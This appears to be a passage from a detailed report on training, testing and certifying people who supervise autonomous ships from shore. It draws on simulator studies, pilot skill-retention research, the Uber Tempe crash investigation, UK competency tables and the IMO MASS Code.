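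Her remedies depend on how quickly things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation should do it. If a failure develops within seconds, the automation must respond reliably, and if it cannot, nobody should build the system unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. For slower failures, people can rely on responses made automatic by frequent training on a realistic simulator. She suggests that operators keep up their general skill by controlling the process by hand briefly in every shift, or in a simulator if that is impractical. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

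Bainbridge supports this argument with studies of process operators and pilots, but she did not test the whole of it in an experiment. The argument applies best to systems that a person must keep running, such as an aircraft in flight. A ship in open water can often slow down or stop, so a supervisor may only have to choose and order a safe action. But in a narrow channel with a strong current, stopping could put the ship aground.

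Doing the job "by hand" involves mental work as well as steering. A navigator without automation has to keep track of the ship's position, decide what to do next and notice when an instrument is wrong. Someone could be good at this mental work and bad at steering, or the reverse.

### Gamers and navigators in a simulator

If manual skills matter in a takeover, navigators should do better than people who have never commanded a ship. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) compared navigators with video gamers. Each of the 32 participants dealt with two simulated emergencies. In the first, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the event and take over without a prompt.

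| Factor | Conditions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Both had useful skills, and neither group excelled over the other |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Ships supervised | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
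| Decision support software | Available or unavailable | Worse performance without it |

The similar results for gamers and navigators are weak evidence that the two groups are equally capable. If half the participants were gamers, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, which is large, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference half that size. Everyone also faced the handover first, so practice could partly explain any difference between the two emergencies.

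The monitoring result is also limited, because 30 minutes is only about as long as Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive, and a supervisor's shift lasts for hours. In an earlier version of the paper, Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023) called this factor "vigilance" and described the navigators as experienced. The later name, "monitoring time", is more accurate for such a short period.

The experiment's emergencies allowed 20 or 60 seconds, so they could not test slower work, such as replanning a voyage around a storm or tracing a fault through several systems. The experiment therefore gives little reason to stop requiring seafaring qualifications of remote operators. It does suggest that a company should not expect those qualifications to make up for too many ships, too little warning or poor software.

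In research on military drones, McKinley, McIntire and Funke (2011), in *Operator Selection for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 30 people: experienced pilots, video gamers, and a control group who were neither. The gamers were best at finding, identifying and tracking targets. They landed a simulated drone about as well as the pilots, and both did better than the control group. The pilots were best at tasks that required attention to several things at once. The sample was small, but the results suggest that someone can learn to handle a remote vehicle without a pilot's career, though managing competing demands may be harder to learn without one.

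### How long a captain needs

The 20 seconds that some of Veitch's participants had is very short for a merchant ship. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (September 2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They treated the call as a kind of takeover because the ship has been running without the captain's involvement until then.

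On average, the captains said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide what to do, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. For their most stressful call, they recalled taking 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 minutes available, which would have left five minutes to act.

However, average times should not be used to decide whether a system is safe. Rødseth and Wennersberg's test, TDL > TMR, uses the longest time a person may need. Some captains said they would need up to ten minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average time available in the most stressful calls. Nine of the 47 captains said they would need five minutes, and Wróbel and colleagues calculate that a ship doing 18 knots covers about 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

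A supervisor ashore would not have to walk to the bridge, but would usually have no officer there to explain the problem. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains thought the officer's handover was fully effective. Only 18 thought the same of the bridge alarms, and 11 found the alarms ineffective. A remote supervisor might therefore start sooner but take longer to understand what is happening.

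The captains' experience had almost no correlation (−0.007) with how long they said they needed. Experience may still matter, because everyone surveyed was a qualified master and the survey did not measure the quality of their decisions. The times are also estimates from memory.

### When nobody raises the alarm

The captains' three minutes begin when somebody calls them, but a supervisor may have to discover the problem first. Digital Ship's *A system is only as good as the operator using it* quotes the researcher Jevon Chan as saying that "70% of participants failed to react to a simple autopilot failure". The figure comes from two simulator experiments in Chan's doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (2024). The thesis confirms the 70%, but calling the fault a "simple autopilot failure" is misleading.

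In the first experiment, 50 people, most of them cadets, each kept three 20-minute watches alone on a simulated bridge. They had paperwork to complete, as they would at sea. During one watch, the rudder moved off centre and the ship began to turn, which the radar showed. During another, the gyrocompass drifted. This instrument tells the autopilot which way the ship is heading, so the autopilot turned the ship while the main heading display continued to show the original course. Participants could have noticed the magnetic compass clicking, the changing positions of other ships or the different reading on the second gyrocompass. (The remaining watch had a series of fire-alarm tests and no steering fault.)

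For the second experiment, Chan recruited 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets with at least a year at sea. They kept one 30-minute watch on a large container ship. After 12 and a half minutes, the compass began to drift by one degree a minute. In both experiments, an alarm eventually sounded because the ship was off its track.

| Response | Rudder fault (50 people) | Compass drift, first experiment (50 people) | Compass drift, second experiment (60 people) |
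|---|---|---|---|
| Reacted before the alarm | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| Reacted only after the alarm | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Did not react in time | 5 | 35 | 42 |

The 70% figure is therefore correct for both experiments, but the autopilot was following a false heading, not malfunctioning. Chan chose a subtle failure in equipment that seafarers consider reliable.

Chan attributes the poor results partly to complacency about automation. This may be right, but comparing the compass and rudder faults does not prove it, because even a thoroughly suspicious navigator would have found the compass fault harder to see. The compass fault made the main displays agree with one another, whereas the radar still showed the turn during the rudder fault.

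In the first experiment, those who reacted to the gyrocompass fault commonly steered the ship back to its course by hand and then switched the autopilot on again. They steered well enough, but unless they also changed to the other gyrocompass, the autopilot would still be following the faulty one. Half of the second and third officers, who were already qualified, did not react to the fault at all.

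Before the second experiment, half the participants watched a five-minute video about situation awareness, complacency and automation bias. The others watched one about autopilots, electronic charts and radar. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), the journal version, reports that 50% of the first group and 10% of the second recognised the fault. The results for officers and cadets below are inferred from these totals and the reported significance tests.

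| Participants who recognised the fault | Video on attention and complacency | Video on technology |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers | 10 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Cadets | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Officers did better than cadets in both groups, so experience probably helped. But officers who had just watched the technical video recognised the fault less often than cadets who had watched the other one, although a difference of five to three could easily be chance.

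The videos had a large effect for five minutes of training, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Participants watched the video immediately beforehand, and a warning about complacency may have led them to expect trouble. The experiment had no group without a video, so the technical video could have distracted people from the ship rather than just failing to help. Every watch in the second experiment included the fault, so a supervisor who became suspicious of everything would have scored well, and Chan could not measure how often such suspicion would lead to a needless intervention.

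The results also depend on how Chan scored the responses. Chan counted people as having recognised the fault only if they called the captain, although three others recorded a fault in the logbook. Eight people switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass, which dealt with the immediate problem. Only three of them then asked the engine crew to test the steering gear, which Chan required for a correct diagnosis.

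Even the fastest participant took 399 seconds to recognise the drift, more than twice as long as the captains said they needed after an emergency call. By then the ship had turned less than seven degrees, which would do little harm in open water but could put it aground in a narrow channel. The time allowed for a takeover has to include the time needed to notice the problem, unless a reliable alarm signals it.

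### What airline pilots retained

Chan's participants had been trained on conventional ships, so his experiments cannot show what happens after years of supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

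The pilots flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Their copilot carried out instructions but offered no advice. The researchers also asked the pilots to navigate using radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, and secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify faulty instruments.

| What the pilots had to do | Errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during arrival while flying by hand | 1 of 96 course assignments |
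| Keep to the assigned speed by hand after abandoning an approach | 14 of 64 speed assignments |
| Set the correct final approach course without the computer | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Hold the assigned altitude when the altimeter was wrong | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Diagnose a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 pilots |

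Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, though the speed errors after an abandoned approach show some lapses, especially when a lot was happening at once. The pilots had more serious trouble keeping track of where they were, what came next and which instruments to trust. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a navigation error.

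In the hardest failure, a blockage made every airspeed display inaccurate. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots triggered it at least four times before resolving the problem. As in Chan's experiments, people who noticed a problem could not always work out what to do about it.

The study does not directly measure decline, because the pilots had not taken these tests earlier in their careers. The comparison between hand and mental skills is also uneven, because eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills, while none practised navigating by radio beacon alone. Some of the difference could therefore come from the amount of practice rather than the kind of skill.

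An older experiment helps answer this objection. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. As Casner and colleagues describe it, the pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they became significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of completed steps and recognising abnormal situations. The pilots practised neither kind of skill during the break, so unequal practice in that period cannot explain the difference.

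Supervising the automation closely might slow the loss of mental skills. The 747 pilots' thoughts drifted from the flight about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose thoughts drifted more also made more navigation errors without the computer (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, but some pilots may simply be more distractible and make more errors for that reason.

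Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare pilots for a new one.

### How quickly skills fade

Skills fade at widely different rates. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 publications and found that performance fell by an average of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. It fell faster on mental tasks and those that demanded accuracy than on physical tasks and those that demanded speed. By contrast, in a 2011 study in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, Boet and colleagues found that doctors retained the ability to perform a complex emergency procedure for at least a year after one simulator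 session.

These studies mostly concern people who stopped practising altogether, whereas a supervisor keeps working in the same field while a machine does part of the job. Doctors who use artificial intelligence (AI) to examine the bowel are in a similar position to supervisors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen.

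The study compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

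The doctors may have become worse at searching for growths, but the study does not establish that AI was the cause. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after its introduction. The decline remained after they adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but other factors could have changed. For example, the centres performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier or more tired doctors might have missed more growths even if they had never used the software.

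Three months is also very little time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. Perhaps the doctors could still recognise a growth but had got used to waiting for the software to highlight it. The difference matters for training, because a lost skill needs practice, while a change of habit might only need regular days without the software. In either case, patients would be worse off if the software failed.

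### Which skills to keep, and how often to practise

Every supervisor who may have to take over needs the mental skills of manual navigation. They must be able to find the ship's position and heading from independent instruments, work out a safe course and notice when readings conflict. The pilots and navigators had the most trouble with this kind of work. Being good at steering does not make up for lacking these skills, because someone who steers accurately by a faulty compass will still go the wrong way.

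Supervisors need to be skilled at manual control only where the emergency plan depends on it. In the MUNIN simulation, for example, supervisors needed a joystick only for close manoeuvring. A centre like this needs someone on duty who can use the joystick well, but not every supervisor has to. The evidence from gamers and drone pilots suggests that this person might learn this skill without a career at sea. It is much less useful for judging whether someone could learn the mental skills that way.

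The intervals below are starting points, based mostly on pilots, because the evidence on people who supervise ships from shore is so thin.

| Skill | Who needs it | Suggested practice | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and close manoeuvring | Anyone the emergency plan relies on to do it | Thorough initial training, then about every six months; more often if they would have only seconds to act | Well-learned hand-eye skills survived four months without flying |
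| Finding the position and planning a safe course without automation | Everyone who may take over | Every three months | Pilots' mental skills had deteriorated after four months |
| Comparing instruments and diagnosing faults | Everyone who may take over | Every three months, with different faults each time | The same deterioration, and the poor results of practising familiar failures |
| Staying alert to errors by the automation | Everyone on watch | A short reminder before the watch, on a trial basis | Chan's video helped immediately, but its lasting effect is unknown |

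An employer could check whether practice sessions are frequent enough by starting each one with a simulated failure, before any coaching. If supervisors do much worse than at the end of the previous session, the gap is too long. Shorter gaps don't require more simulator time. Two full days a year, with eight failures each, could become four half-days with four failures each, which would cut the gap from six months to three.

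Supervisors can also get some practice during a quiet shift. A supervisor could work out when the ship should turn before the system displays its next turn, then compare the two answers. Airline crews already informally check the computer's calculation of where to begin the descent. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring of this kind, but they question how long anyone can concentrate on a system that seldom fails. Supervisors would therefore still need the simulator sessions, where the system fails and they have to manage without it.

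## How supervisory competence is tested

An employer can use practice sessions to check whether a supervisor's skills are fading. An examiner has the harder task of deciding whether a few hours of testing justify putting someone in charge of a ship for years. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which certifies British seafarers, is piloting a scheme that sets out what candidates should be able to do and how to judge them.

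### The British competency tables

The tables in the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* have five columns: a broad competence, a number for each requirement, the knowledge or proficiency needed, the acceptable ways to demonstrate it, and the criterion for judging the result.

Under row 1.08, the candidate must explain a remote operator's responsibility to intervene in automated and autonomous functions. They can demonstrate this through an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training, an examination, or a combination of these. To meet the criterion, they must explain what the automation can and cannot do, and recognise when it needs intervention.

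The criterion is more demanding than the knowledge it is meant to assess. A candidate can explain a responsibility in an essay, but an examiner has to show them situations, including some in which they should do nothing, to find out whether they recognise when to act. The fourth column has the same wording in every row, so it does not settle which kind of test to use. Under that wording, a written examination could be enough even for avoiding a collision in a narrow channel. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) leaves the training provider to choose a method that is reliable and suits the competence. Two approved providers could therefore test row 1.08 very differently.

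A criterion separates safe supervisors from unsafe ones only if the unsafe ones fail it more often. Some of the criteria separate the two groups much better than others.

| Row | Criterion, in brief | Whether it separates safe supervisors from unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Applies terminology correctly | Hardly, because almost anyone can learn the terms |
| 3.03 | Follows the procedure for transferring control, without losing control of the vessel's systems | Yes, for this task, because the examiner can see a failure |
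| 4.11 | Recognises unreliable sensor information and does not act on "scanty information" | Yes, if the test includes misleading information that tempts the candidate to act |
| 7.02 | Detects targets at "an adequate range" and identifies them | Only once somebody has defined an adequate range |

Correct use of terminology (row 1.01) works better as an entry requirement than as evidence of safe supervision, because someone can use every term correctly and still miss an alarm. Terminology still matters, since a supervisor who reports that a ship is in a "safe state" when it is still under way could mislead whoever takes over.

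Row 7.02 shows how an examiner could make a vague criterion measurable. In the earlier crossing example, the supervisor had to begin assessing the situation nine minutes before the collision. At 12 knots, each ship would then be 1.8 nautical miles from the crossing point and about 2.5 miles from the other ship, so an adequate range in that encounter is at least 2.5 miles. The range would have to be greater if a ship were faster or the supervisor needed more time.

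### Guidance in force and recognised courses

The pilot has not replaced the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's existing guidance, *MGN 703* (2024), which covers unmanned vessels certified under the British workboat code. *MGN 703* makes owners responsible for ensuring that remote operators are trained and competent before they start work. An annex lists what the training should cover, such as the responsibility to intervene in automated navigation and the transfer of control to a back-up centre. The pilot tables add methods and criteria for assessing competence, which the annex lacks.

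Training companies can ask the agency to assess their courses against this guidance. Marine Link's *SeaBot Maritime MASS Remote Operator Training Course Recognized* (2026) reports that SeaBot's course at the University of Plymouth gained recognition in May 2026, after being formally assessed while it was running. The course combines theory, practical exercises and simulated scenarios. Recognition is evidence about the teaching, but someone would have to study graduates at work to learn whether they supervise more safely.

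Under the pilot scheme, candidates must already hold a suitable seafaring certificate, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025). After a course of at least 40 hours, they can stand watch. They then need 120 hours of watchkeeping, spread over at least 15 days, before they can take the management course.

Those 120 hours will seldom test candidates' ability to intervene when the automation cannot handle a situation. If a ship needs intervention at random about once every 500 hours, as in the earlier illustration, roughly four in five candidates will finish without a real intervention, so evidence of this ability has to come from a simulator.

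### What a simulator test should measure

Suppose a candidate is supervising the cargo ship from a simulated shore centre. The examiner should record five abilities separately, because a candidate can be good at one and poor at another.

| Ability | What the examiner records | How a candidate might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The time from the first visible sign of trouble until the candidate reports it | Waits for an alarm that comes too late |
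| Diagnosis | The cause the candidate names and the evidence they checked | Blames the current when the compass is faulty |
| Intervention | Whether the order came before the last safe moment, and how much room it left | Turns in time, but into the path of a third vessel |
| Restraint | The number of needless takeovers and the harm each could do | Orders a turn just as the ship begins its own |
| Handing back | Whether the candidate dealt with the fault, selected the right mode and checked that the automation resumed correctly | Switches on an autopilot that is still following the faulty compass |

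Some of the navigators in Chan's experiments steered well but failed at handing back in this way. If an examiner averaged the marks, a candidate who steered well could pass despite a dangerous handback, so candidates should have to pass each part.

The British tables cover some of this. Row 4.11 touches on restraint, and rows 3.03 and 3.04 cover transferring control between workstations and between shore centres. Handing control back to the automation is a different task, because there is no person receiving control who can ask about something the supervisor forgot to mention.

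Examiners can easily forget to test restraint because they naturally think of a test as a series of system failures. A candidate who took over every time would get full marks for detection in such a test. At least half the situations should therefore need no intervention, and some of these should look alarming. For example, a ship might make an unusually wide turn to avoid shallow water that appears only on a detailed chart.

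### Freezing the simulation

A candidate's actions do not always show what they understood. They may turn the right way for the wrong reason, or leave the automation alone because they have not noticed another ship. SAGAT, which pauses a simulation to ask questions with right answers, can help examiners tell whether a candidate chose not to intervene or missed the problem.

The examiner stops the simulation, hides the displays and asks about the situation at that moment. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that the stops come at random times, and that asking immediately avoids the problems of asking after the exercise, when people have forgotten details and may reconstruct what they knew from how things turned out.

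The examiner could ask where the crossing ship is, which ship must give way, and how close the two will pass if neither turns. These questions test perception, understanding and prediction, respectively. The supervisor should also have to say which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. The examiner then compares the answers with the simulator's record, allowing a stated margin of error, such as half a mile.

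Endsley, who developed the technique of pausing an exercise to ask questions, found in two studies that the pauses did not disturb participants' normal behaviour and that limits on memory did not spoil their answers. This supports using pauses in research. In an examination, however, asking which ship must give way could alert a candidate to a ship they had missed, so their later actions would be poor evidence that they had noticed it themselves. The simplest solution is to end the run after the questions and measure takeovers in other runs.

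Salmon and colleagues' *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* points out that researchers do not agree on one model of situation awareness, and that most measures, including SAGAT, fit a particular model. A high score therefore shows that the candidate knew what the question writer considered important. If the writer left out questions about the automation's mode, a candidate could score full marks without knowing which mode the automation was in.

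For work that people cannot easily pause, such as supervising a real ship, *Situation Awareness* suggests asking questions as the work goes on. This is less intrusive than pausing the work but allows fewer questions. During a quiet period, a shift leader could ask a supervisor when the ship will next turn, then wait to see whether the answer was right.

### Intervention as signal detection

Signal detection theory provides a way to score detection and restraint together. Researchers developed it partly for radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint mark on the screen was an aircraft. A supervisor's decisions have the same four possible outcomes: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

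| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor takes over | Hit | False alarm |
| Supervisor leaves the automation alone | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of situations needing intervention in which the supervisor takes over. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other situations in which they take over anyway. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the supervisor distinguishes the two kinds of situation:

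d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 95% gives 1.64 and 2% gives −2.05. A supervisor with 95% hits and 2% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 1.64 + 2.05, or about 3.7. A supervisor with 95% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.2, though a test containing only failures would give both supervisors the same mark. Someone who takes over at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero.

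A supervisor with a very good d′ can still make many needless interventions when real problems are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 situations need intervention. A supervisor with a 95% hit rate will intervene in 95 of them. A 2% false-alarm rate in the other 99,900 adds 1,998 needless interventions, so only 95 of the 2,093 interventions, or about 1 in 22, are correct.

In a test where half the situations need intervention, the same candidate would be right in about 98% of their interventions. An examiner who reported that figure as the candidate's accuracy would badly mislead the employer about what to expect.

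Whether 1 in 22 is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless intervention does. Slowing a ship needlessly 21 times in open water is worthwhile if it prevents one collision, but cutting an aircraft's engine that often is not. The Watchkeeper case showed the harm that even one needless engine cut can do.

A supervisor who becomes more willing to intervene can also score more hits but raise more false alarms, while becoming less willing can reduce both. All three supervisors below have the same sensitivity, with a d′ of 3.7.

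| Willingness to intervene | Hits | False alarms | Interventions that are needed, if 1 situation in 1,000 needs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 99% | 8.5% | 1 in 87 |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 1 in 22 |
| Low | 80% | 0.2% | About 1 in 4 |

An employer could teach a supervisor to move up or down this table by explaining which mistakes matter most. To improve d′, the supervisor needs a better understanding of the situation or a better display. Examiners should therefore test candidates on the displays they will use at work, since a low score may be due to the display.

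The formula assumes that the evidence for and against intervening follows two bell curves with the same spread, which may not be true. Examiners also have to divide a continuous watch into separate situations. If one examiner counts each encounter with another ship as a situation and another counts each minute, they will calculate different false-alarm rates for the same watch.

### How many situations a test needs

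A candidate who handles ten failures correctly has done well, but ten successes are weak evidence of high reliability. If a supervisor handles each failure correctly with probability R, the chance of n successes in a row is R to the power n. To support a claim that R is at least 95%, with 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that someone at exactly 95% would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

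0.95^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 59. For a claim of 99% reliability, it is 299.

| Successes without a failure | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

At eight simulated failures a day, a test with 59 failures would take more than seven days, and one with 299 would take more than 37. At the 16 failures a year suggested earlier for practice, collecting 59 results would take nearly four years, and the supervisor's ability might change in that time. The results also support a claim only about the kinds of failure tested. If there are eight kinds and the employer wants the same assurance about each, the candidate needs 472 successes, 59 for each kind.

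A long test that allows no mistakes also fails many good candidates. Someone who is 99% reliable has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 59 situations. Allowing one mistake would be fairer, but the test would then need 93 situations to support the same claim.

Few employers could afford to run enough scenarios to show that each supervisor is 95% reliable, and examiners should not certify that level on the basis of ten. Examiners can learn more from each scenario by recording times and distances as well as passes. Always acting with four minutes to spare is better evidence of competence than always acting with four seconds to spare. An employer could also combine the results of many supervisors to measure how well the group performs, but this would not show whether a particular member is safe.

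Measuring false alarms takes even more situations. To show with 95% confidence that someone takes over needlessly less than once in 1,000 situations, an employer would need to observe 2,995 situations that require no intervention, without a single false alarm. Ordinary shifts supply plenty of these. The employer can therefore measure hits in the simulator and false alarms from the shift log, provided someone checks whether each intervention was necessary.

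### Agreement between assessors

These calculations assume that examiners can tell success from failure, but two competent assessors might reasonably disagree when applying a criterion such as "an adequate range".

Suppose two assessors mark 100 recorded exercises. They both pass 85 and both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90%, which sounds reassuring, but they agree on only 5 of the 15 exercises that at least one of them failed. Because each passes 90% of candidates, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

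κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between markers, corrected for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. A borderline candidate's result would depend heavily on who marks the exercise.

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency requires training providers to give instructors a pass or fail criterion for each simulated or practical assessment and train them to use it. Providers must also record simulated assessments and have an appeals process. A second assessor could mark a sample of the recordings without seeing the first assessor's results. If the two disagreed, the provider could rewrite the criterion, for example by replacing "adequate" with a specific distance.

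Assessors must have at least 400 hours of experience as remote operators. If operators get one call for help every 500 hours on average, an assessor with exactly 400 hours has a 45% chance of never having made a real intervention. Such an assessor may have learned a great deal about communications and remote steering, but will need simulator practice before judging how others respond to failing automation.

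### Candidates who expect a failure

Like trainees in a simulator, people taking a test expect something to go wrong, so they watch more closely than usual and intervene more readily. In the signal detection table, a supervisor's hit rate might fall from 99% in the examination to 80% on a quiet night with no change in sensitivity, which would raise the share of problems missed from 1% to 20%. The results of Chan's short video about complacency give some reason to take this possibility seriously.

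Candidates deserve to know how the examiner will judge them. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency requires providers to explain the assessment method, criteria and conditions before a simulated assessment. An examiner can explain these without revealing whether or when a fault will occur.

A test that preserves surprise cannot include many failures. If one two-hour watch in four contained a failure, a candidate would need about 472 hours in the simulator to face 59 failures. Using two kinds of test would be more practical. A rapid series of situations can measure how well someone detects and handles problems when alert. An occasional long, mostly uneventful watch can show whether their attention lasts, although each candidate will face too few failures for a precise score.

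Employers could also insert simulated faults into real shifts. This would be more realistic, but a supervisor might mistake a real alarm for a test and ignore it. A colleague would have to watch the actual ship until the exercise was over.

### Retesting after a software update

A test result describes how a person performs with a particular version of the automation. When the update in the earlier example delayed the cargo ship's turns, the supervisor's false-alarm rate rose from about 25% to 100%, even though their navigation had not got worse.

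Rows 5.06 and 5.07 of the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* require remote operators to follow procedures for software updates and rollbacks, and to identify and record the version in use. These records would help an investigator after an accident, but they are not evidence that the operator knows how a new version behaves.

Repeating the full examination after every update would be impractical, because monthly updates with 59 failures each would mean 708 simulated failures a year for each supervisor. The employer could instead run the new software through a library of recorded encounters, with no supervisor present, and compare its behaviour with the old version's. If only the timing of turns has changed, supervisors need a short retest on crossing ships, including some the system handles correctly and some it misses. If nothing they rely on has changed, a note to supervisors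 may be enough.

The comparison can miss a change that appears only in situations outside the library, so engineers should also tell supervisors what they intended to change. Until supervisors pass the retest, the employer could keep using the old version or assign fewer ships to each person.

### Able in training, inattentive on shift

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to monitor the car and intervene if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

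Uber had trained its operators for this kind of hazard. The course lasted at least three weeks and included a closed track with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that trainees had to pass every test and a final exam. The operator in Tempe had since completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB concluded that her licensing, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash.

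The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards it for nearly a third of the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

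The car's design made the operator's job difficult. Its system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed braking for a second, partly to let the operator take control. Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

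A test score can overstate how many hazards an operator will notice when they don't watch the road constantly. An operator who notices 95% of hazards while looking at the road, but looks at it only two-thirds of the time, will notice about 63% overall. This assumes that hazards arise independently of where the operator is looking and that the operator never notices a hazard that arises while they are looking away. With an examiner present, the same person would probably look at the road throughout the test and score 95%.

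Uber's cars had cameras facing the driver's seat, so the company could check what operators did when nobody was testing them. Supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's before the crash. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but it usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation, so the count doesn't measure how common violations were. The Tempe operator had a clean record and received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017. According to the NTSB, the bonus depended on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could assess without checking whether she was watching the road.

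After the crash, Uber returned to putting two people in each car and installed cameras. If the operator looked away for several seconds, the cameras sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. An outside review also recommended periodic unannounced checks. The number of checks can be calculated in the same way as the length of an examination. One recording is enough to catch someone who uses a phone on every shift, but if someone does so on one shift in ten, a manager needs to watch recordings of 29 randomly chosen shifts to have a 95% chance of catching them.

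## What the rules require at sea, on the road and in the air

Uber designed the Tempe operator's training, set her exam and decided how often to review recordings of her work. Governments can leave all of these decisions to the company or set some of them in law. Laws differ in whom they treat as the supervisor, which licence that person must already hold, what further training they need, and who certifies them.

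### A master who may work ashore

At sea, the main international text is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so its clauses use "should" rather than "must". It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, but only where the flag state (the country whose flag the ship flies) considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships or high-speed cargo craft. IMO also invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage.

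The Code divides the supervisor's job between two people. A remote operator is "a qualified person" whom a company employs or engages to operate some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre. The master is responsible for the ship at all times, however automated it is, and should have the means to intervene. Leite Neves da Luz writes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the office of master remains but its location changes.

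A master can work ashore, but should be aboard whenever there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would require a master aboard whenever a technician was making repairs. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible for the ship at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

The chapter on manning relies on approval rather than a limit on how many ships one master may have. A centre needs a separate manning document for each ship, and if it operates several, every flag state concerned should approve its plan for sharing out the watches. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of the original approval. When a ship's emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control that ship until the emergency is over. A master with six ships would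 therefore need colleagues ready to take over the other five.

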